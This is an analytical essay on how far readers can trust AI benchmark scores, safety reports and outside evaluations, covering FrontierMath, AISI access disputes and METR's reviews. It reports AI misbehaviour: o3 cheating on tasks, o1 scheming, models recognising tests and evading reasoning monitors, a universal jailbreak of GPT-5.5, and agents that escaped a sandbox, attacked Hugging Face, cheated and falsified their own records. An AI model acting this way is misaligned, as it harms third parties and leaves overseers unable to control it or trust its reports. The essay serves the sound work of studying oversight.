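OpenAI's access gave readers only weak grounds to suspect cheating, since any company that pays for a test might want to see it. The lack of a finished held-out set mattered more, because that set would have provided a check. Late disclosure made the problem worse by leading people to think the check was already in place. A reader who learned in January that OpenAI had the answers had good reason to trust the December score less, even if they thought OpenAI was honest.

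### Held-out problems

Epoch admitted fault and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It now publishes the terms. OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that Epoch added in July 2025, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 non-public questions in Tiers 1–3 but solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 non-public problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Withholding the questions, as in Tier 4, gives stronger protection than withholding only the solutions, because a company that has a question can pay a mathematician to answer it.

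Epoch runs most of the published tests itself. When xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. It then published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4, which is better evidence of its independence than the promise.

The held-out problems let Epoch compare how OpenAI's models did on problems the company had answers to and on problems it didn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the January 2026 results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

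| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If the models had memorized many of the answers, the scores in the first column should be clearly higher, but in Tier 4 they are lower. Epoch called the GPT-5.2 Pro result "no evidence of over-fitting", which is right, but weaker than evidence that there was no over-fitting. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from having seen the others. A rival model's scores on the same two groups would help show whether they differ in difficulty, since the rival had seen neither.

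Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so the ten-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The comparison could reveal that a model had memorized most of the answers, but it could easily miss a small advantage.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems provided another check. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Memorizing the original answer from OpenAI's files would not have been enough to solve the harder version.

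### The corrected problems and the 2026 scores

Because the questions were secret, outsiders could inspect only twelve of the 350 and had little chance of finding mistakes in the rest. In May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 43 were in Tier 4.

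Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set and that their ranking stayed similar. The increase is mild evidence against memorization. A model that had memorized a wrong answer from the key would have gained a point on the old version and lost it on the new one. Models seem instead to have been giving correct answers that the old key marked wrong. Comparing their answers problem by problem would be a much stronger test.

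The corrections make the scores from 2024 and 2025 a poor guide to what those models could do, and newer systems have scored far higher. In May 2026, before the corrections, a Google system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch entered the problems itself and that Google's developers did not see them. The system had no limit on computing, so its score isn't directly comparable with Epoch's usual results, but it shows that a company without OpenAI's access could do very well.

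In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name had scored 98% on Tier 4, which leaves about one of the 43 problems unsolved. If the score covers the whole tier, Astra must also have solved nearly all the held-out problems, so OpenAI's access to the other problems cannot explain the result. A score this high also means that Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

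In the same month, Epoch introduced a test that doesn't depend on hidden solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 unsolved problems for which a program checks each proof. Because nobody has solved these problems, OpenAI cannot have an answer key. But Epoch warns that some of the formal statements of the problems may contain errors.

### Whether people believed the later scores

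Journalists and researchers kept using FrontierMath after the dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported the January 2026 record as Epoch's test result, a year after the outlet had covered OpenAI's quiet funding of the benchmark. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, includes the scores with a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark. Google let Epoch test its system on FrontierMath even though a competitor had paid for it. This suggests that people who use benchmarks accept FrontierMath, but no one seems to have surveyed the contributors or the public about whether they regained trust.

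The later scores deserved more confidence than the December 2024 one, mainly because Epoch had run most of the tests and could compare held-out problems with the rest. Readers could also see from the published terms which comparison to ask for, which they could not have learned from an apology alone. It is harder to say how much these changes affected what people believed, because other companies' models were also improving quickly, and a high score in 2026 was less surprising than 25% had been in 2024.

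None of this settled the original claim. *Thinking Machines* still calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial". Later tests of other models cannot show how the December version of o3 would have done on problems OpenAI had never seen.

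## Safety reports and outside testing before a model is released

FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, and a wrong score on it does little harm. Developers also test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and they cite the results as a reason to release the model. Readers of these safety claims depend on the developer, which both writes the report and decides how much access to give outsiders who might test the model themselves.

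### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and said a card would come later. Google published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed one on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play. In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise. Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

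The parliamentarians had objected that nobody could read about the tests when the model came out, and Google's reply that testing had taken place did not really answer them. Google could argue that it had not broken its Seoul promise, which set no deadline for publication. But calling the model experimental made little difference to the people already using it, who had to decide whether to rely on it during the weeks when they had no report.

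### Conclusions without thresholds

A report published promptly can still give readers little reason to accept its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that developers usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe. He also thought they were underestimating their models' abilities and publishing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

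Suppose a model correctly answers 45% of the questions on a virology test, specialists average 25%, and the developer concludes that the model could not help a novice make a weapon. The developer may be right, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work. But the test supports that conclusion only if some score would have led the developer to conclude otherwise, so readers need to know what that score is.

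Developers have some reason to keep the details of tests about dangerous biology private, because good questions could help people who want to cause harm. They can still state in advance which result would worry them.

Developers also decide how much space to give outside testers' findings. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) has about two pages on AISI's tests and less than one on those by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Readers who want more than a summary need the testers' own reports.

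The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on the information they publish. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had rewritten the criteria and added several secretive companies, so the fall does not mean that the same companies became that much more secretive. Companies earn points for publishing information whether or not it is reassuring.

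The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. The panel could judge only what companies had published or told the institute, so a company with good but secret practices would get a poor grade.

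### How a limited test can mislead

Outside testing could fill some of the gaps in a company's report, but restrictions on testers make a dangerous model more likely to pass.

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. If testers have to leave these safeguards on, a model that can attack a network may refuse to, and they will record a failure. Anyone who gets past the safeguards can still use that ability. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is a general method of getting past its safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), finding it took six hours of expert work.

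Testing a model with its safeguards off leaves a different gap in the evidence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions. Someone judging a release needs to know both what the model can do and how well the final safeguards work. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness in GPT-5.5 and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so, as Transformer pointed out, readers had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

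Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can stop it from refusing harmful requests. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A tester who can only type questions may see such a model refuse every request about a pathogen and conclude that it is safe, though a malicious user could train the refusals away. OpenAI did this kind of training itself before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, and asked outsiders to review the work rather than repeat it. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and expertise to do such training. The reviewers saw samples of the model's output and got OpenAI to change its method. They could spot flaws in the plan this way, but would have had more trouble noticing if OpenAI had carried it out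 carelessly.

A tester may also need to read the model's reasoning, the working text it produces before it answers. Suppose testers leave a password in plain view in a simulated office, and the model doesn't use it. If the model remarks in its reasoning that the office is probably fake, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one. Testers who see only its actions will record good behaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so reading the reasoning is probably a weaker check than it used to be.

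Short deadlines make testers less likely to find a weakness. Suppose a weakness takes 40 hours to find on average, with an equal chance of success in every hour. Testers with two working days (16 hours) have about a 33% chance of finding it, while testers with three weeks (120 hours) have about a 95% chance. A reader who was at first 50% sure that the model had such a weakness should be 40% sure if a two-day test doesn't find it, but only about 5% sure if a three-week test doesn't.

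Limits on how long a model can work have a similar effect. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design and build. The model needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after four hours, it would have recorded a failure.

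A company that can block publication can mislead readers even if every test is sound. Suppose ten groups test a model, and seven find nothing wrong while three find a serious problem. If the company approves the seven clean reports and only one of the other three, readers will see seven clean results out of eight.

### METR and o3

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, worked under several of these limits when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It had access for about three weeks before the release and used only simple scaffolds. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It caught o3 cheating on a small share of its tasks. METR thought it unlikely that o3 would behave maliciously in other ways, but warned that its tests would not have caught such behavior. It concluded that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough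 to manage the risks.

These caveats made METR's report more useful than a bare score in OpenAI's system card would have been. Readers knew they could treat METR's scores as minimums and should not count the tests as evidence that o3 was free of hidden malice.

### OpenAI's terms for testers

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay every tester, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

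Testers can get a good deal of access under these terms. For GPT-5, groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several others read the model's reasoning directly. But by default, testers get only models and information that OpenAI intends to make public. OpenAI gives them more if it decides that an important safety question requires it.

The contract excerpts treat the output of any unreleased model, including unreleased versions, as confidential. Some of the most informative tests use versions without safeguards, which OpenAI never releases. If OpenAI abandoned a model because testing had gone badly, readers would learn the results only with its permission. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so testers may need permission to tell readers about the restrictions they worked under.

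OpenAI has allowed some unflattering findings to be published. It lists Apollo's report on the earlier model o1 among the work it reviewed, and that report described the model scheming against its instructions in tests. This is evidence that OpenAI does not suppress every bad finding, but outsiders cannot tell how many findings it did not approve.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and that sensitive forms of access need strict security. The security concern is well founded, because tests with the safeguards off can themselves cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls, and was able to resume most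 of its work by 1 October. These concerns do not explain why a company should be able to veto a finding that contains no secrets.

### The UK institute's access up to 2026

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Several leading companies agreed there that governments should be able to test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given AISI early access. AISI had announced in February that it had begun testing models before release. Both accounts could be true if AISI had early access to only a few models.

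Access then became more regular. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. In 2025, AISI examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

By April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three out of ten attempts. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

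### Washington steps in

The US government was meanwhile taking a closer interest in new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order was so hard to apply. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The episode still alarmed other countries'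 institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported this about nine days later and said it was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, comparable American organisations got access, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

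On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. If a new model can find flaws in government software, it makes some sense for the government to see the model first.

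On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so companies could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI's later work suggests that access resumed, at least for OpenAI's models. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its November release, and that the public version had stricter safeguards. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its new models with AISI before release.

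The damage to outside checking depends on whether American tests can replace British ones. AISI is much larger than its American counterpart. The Star puts AISI's total government funding at £360 million, while the American centre was due to get about $10 million in 2026. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than the American centre. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, seemed less worried. He told a parliamentary committee in a letter, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, that the institute could still test a range of models representing industry-wide jumps in ability.

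### Refusal or restriction

Readers learn much less about a developer when a government forbids outside testers from accessing its model than when the developer itself refuses, because the ban applies to safe and unsafe models alike. They still lack the extra confidence that a passed test would have given them.

The June order was clearly a restriction, because it came in a letter from the commerce secretary and Anthropic had to comply. Other cases were less clear. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". The public learned of his objection only because somebody leaked the memo, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes. In August the White House described government approval of the companies' partner lists as voluntary,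 but sources who spoke to CNBC disputed this, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Mythos 5.1 was the most confusing case. For two weeks after the Financial Times story, the public knew that Anthropic had not shared the model, but not why. Anthropic's announcement contained a clue. It said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports Politico's view that Anthropic "appears to have agreed" to the White House request, but Anthropic declined to comment.

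The American official said the US government's policy had been to review every new frontier model first, but that doesn't explain why AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. The US government may have already finished its own review of Astra, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed. Journalists described the same events both as a White House request and as a refusal by Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported the request under a subheading that said Anthropic had "declined to submit a model for testing".

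A company can also turn down a request, unlike an order, so a developer with something to hide might welcome a request it could have resisted. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company refused access for its own reasons and that a government prevented it. If refusal alone would lower the reader's confidence from 90% to 82%, as in the earlier example, and a ban would leave it unchanged, the reader's confidence should now be 86%. A blameless company therefore loses some credibility, while one with a bad model loses less than it should. Either the company or the government could remove the uncertainty by publishing the request, unless the request itself was secret.

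Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the case that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law requiring such testing would stop a developer from quietly refusing it, but would not necessarily override an American order.

### What Europe and California require

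The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most large American developers have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta has not. The most extensive requirements of California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power.

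| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety report | Goes to the EU's AI Office, normally before release | Goes to the public, no later than release |
| What the public sees | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
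| Information held back | The public summary can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow |

Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code also addresses some of the limits described earlier by calling for evaluators to have suitable access and enough time, such as 20 working days. But the full results go to regulators, so the public may still have to trust officials about evidence it has not seen.

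SB 53 makes more information public but provides less assurance that anyone has checked it. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their reports for five years. A developer releasing a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro would normally have to publish a report on the day of release. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, so a developer might again call a release experimental, but that argument would be weak for a product offered to the general public.

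Neither set of rules gives the UK institute a right to test anything.

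## Redacted reports and the outsiders who saw the full record

The European and Californian rules both let developers withhold parts of a safety report from the public. Readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether the missing passages would change its conclusion, but an outsider who has read the full report may be able to tell them. METR, the nonprofit that tested o3, did this for an Anthropic report in 2025. A year later, it examined OpenAI's records of a serious security incident under much tighter conditions.

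### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the people using them, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting the data used to train later models. Anthropic wrote it as practice for reports that its safety policy might one day require. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

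They argued that Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them. They also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which describes what METR saw. METR received both the full text and the version Anthropic planned to publish, so it could compare them. Anthropic also gave METR the draft internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

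Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's redactions as well as its argument. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's public reasons for the cuts were the real ones, and whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests with the public's. It also considered whether any missing passage affected its disagreements with the report.

The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its data, trained its models and changed them between generations, along with the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR agreed that the missing details could plausibly have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

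METR found only two redactions that mattered to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and the other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both helped rule out a sudden jump in ability that the published tests might have missed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the final report that it had shared this information with METR.

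### The answer that changed

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability or penalised it for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to leave its bad intentions out of its reasoning and still act on them, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would see nothing wrong.

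Anthropic at first replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The correction is the best evidence that the review accomplished something. Anthropic had apparently been mistaken about its own training, and marking redactions, however carefully, would not have revealed that to the public. Similarly, some researchers who submitted trials to *Anaesthesia* had found their own mistakes once an editor asked for the data.

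METR's main disagreement with the report concerned the same problem. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and could learn to recognise a test in the same way. If so, the behaviour tests Anthropic relied on would be less reassuring than the company claimed. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, which might be fairly easy if the company took no precautions.

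METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic had fixed many of the issues and METR had added some new ones to the list.

### What the review lets a reader infer

A reader can learn more from the public report and METR's review together than from the report alone, but has to take somebody's word at each step.

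| What the reader wants to know | How METR checked | What the reader still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Anthropic remove anything without marking it? | It compared the full and public versions | METR's care and honesty |
| Did the cuts fit the reasons Anthropic gave? | It read the missing passages | METR's judgement of what would help a competitor or a criminal |
| Does the full text support the conclusion? | It assessed the argument and published its disagreements | METR's expertise |
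| Are the internal facts in the full text true? | It asked questions and interviewed one employee | Mostly Anthropic |

The last row is the weakest. METR said it could not directly verify the estimates of computing power, which were among the few redactions that mattered. It had also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to METR's list, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

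One interview is a weak check. If one of Anthropic's answers were false, and three in ten of the relevant employees knew it and would say so, a single interview would have a 30% chance of exposing it and five would have an 83% chance. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gave more people an opportunity to object.

Another invented example shows how much the weakest row matters. Suppose that out of 100 reports like this one, 90 are sound, six rest on a bad argument and four rest on false internal figures. Suppose also that a reviewer with the full text catches 80% of the bad arguments but none of the false figures. The 90 sound reports would pass, along with about one with a bad argument and all four with false figures. A pass would therefore raise a reader's confidence that a report is sound from 90% to about 95%, and more than three-quarters of the remaining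 doubt would be about figures the reviewer could not test. If the reader suspects METR of being too friendly and thinks there is an even chance that it would approve anything, their confidence should rise only to about 92%.

Anthropic could also read METR's review before publication, because the two had signed a non-disclosure agreement. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would read the review to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing. Readers could not have learned this from the review's text alone, since a review that a company has softened looks much like one it hasn't changed.

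### Later reviews

A review covers only the version of a report that the reviewer read, and a company can edit its report afterwards. When METR assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, it reviewed the version of 11 February and then the version of 3 March, and explained the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. It promised another update if further changes to the report affected its opinion. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought that more analysis would improve some parts.

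METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reported that it had seen five passages missing from the public version and that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. These reviews suggest that showing METR the unredacted text had become a regular practice at Anthropic, though the company could still stop at any time.

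In May 2026, METR published its own frontier risk report, which gave readers an outsider's findings about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) as well as its comments on a developer's findings. METR found that agents had much worse judgement than human experts, and that they often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Anthropic's 2025 argument relied partly on the limited abilities of Opus 4, so it gives little reassurance about the more capable agents of 2026.

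### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information to help them cheat on the test.

OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research (another AI safety nonprofit) under contract to METR began on the evening of 29 July. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six there over three visits, as they explain in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

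Their main evidence was the messages the agents had sent one another and transcripts of what each agent had done and why.

| Visit | What the researchers had | How complete they thought the transcripts were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 280 transcripts chosen by OpenAI and, late on the last day, the full set of messages | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same material, with more time to study it | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
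| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The vast majority of the activity |

After the first visit, the researchers asked OpenAI for a much broader set of records. They also offered to work with what they had if they could describe its gaps in their report. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the broader set would take much longer to compile. During the second visit, the researchers picked messages at random, found 15 related to the attack, and could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger version of the check, concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of such activity, and invited the researchers back to see a fuller set.

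The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they used its models free of charge, which they estimated would otherwise have cost about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

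The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case the researchers could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had shut the model down after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either.

### How much the conditions matter

The late transcripts made the final report more credible than it would have been after two days. The researchers repeated their check with the fuller set and traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in that set, though for six of the 99 they could not find the exact action. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, there would have been only about a 4% chance of at most one failure. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check cannot rule out a gap in both, but it is much better evidence than a statement that the records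 were complete.

The extra material also changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records. A report published after the first visit might have given the public an honest but incomplete account, based on transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

There were more records than three people could read in the time available, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the transcripts. About one in twenty of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. METR's May report had already given reasons for caution about such work. The count of roughly 700 agents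 that joined the attack came from this kind of analysis, so it is probably less exact than it looks.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, although the researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and general terms of their work. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers could see the larger gaps, such as a missing passage about how the main model was trained. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and the researchers marked where they had paraphrased instead. These restrictions probably did little damage to the main findings, but readers who want to judge an agent's intentions for themselves would need its actual words.

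Unmarked changes are harder to judge than visible redactions. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of this was no doubt ordinary editing, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better and could correct misunderstandings. But readers cannot compare the drafts, so they cannot tell whether, for example, a finding was moved from the start of a section to the end. They should therefore give more weight to the report's specific findings than to its general impression of how alarming the incident was.

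In a footnote, the researchers admitted that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their worry was reasonable, because the public would learn less in the long run if one harsh report led every developer to keep investigators out. But it leaves readers of this report worse off, because the account they get was shaped partly by concern about future access.

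METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and anyone who knew how it got access could already have guessed at the pressure. The admission in the footnote helps a careful reader by confirming that the pressure had some effect and showing its likely direction, towards sparing OpenAI, though not its size. A less careful reader might trust the report less than one written under the same pressure that didn't disclose it, which would punish METR for its honesty. An admission would also lose much of its value if evaluators added the same sentence to every report.

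Critics could fairly say the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the researchers back. The researchers still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that agents knew the attack was outside their task and hardly ever considered telling a human. OpenAI told Reuters that redacting confidential information was its standard practice and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By October it was negotiating terms for evaluators who would work inside the company for longer periods.

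### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. They made their account public on 8 October, and OpenAI replied within hours.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as suggesting he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so and invited the company to put any specific concerns to the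 three of them in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Wang gave a different account, saying that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in The Indian Express (2026), referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in a letter to the company's safety committee. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group.

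The two sides agree that communication with METR came up in at least one of the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the additional breach of trust was. It said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

### What silence does to staff and outsiders

Employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about who is right. Suppose nine in ten employers with good grounds for a dismissal would keep the details private, and every employer with bad grounds would do so. A reader who started out undecided should then move from 50% to about 53% confidence that the employees are right.

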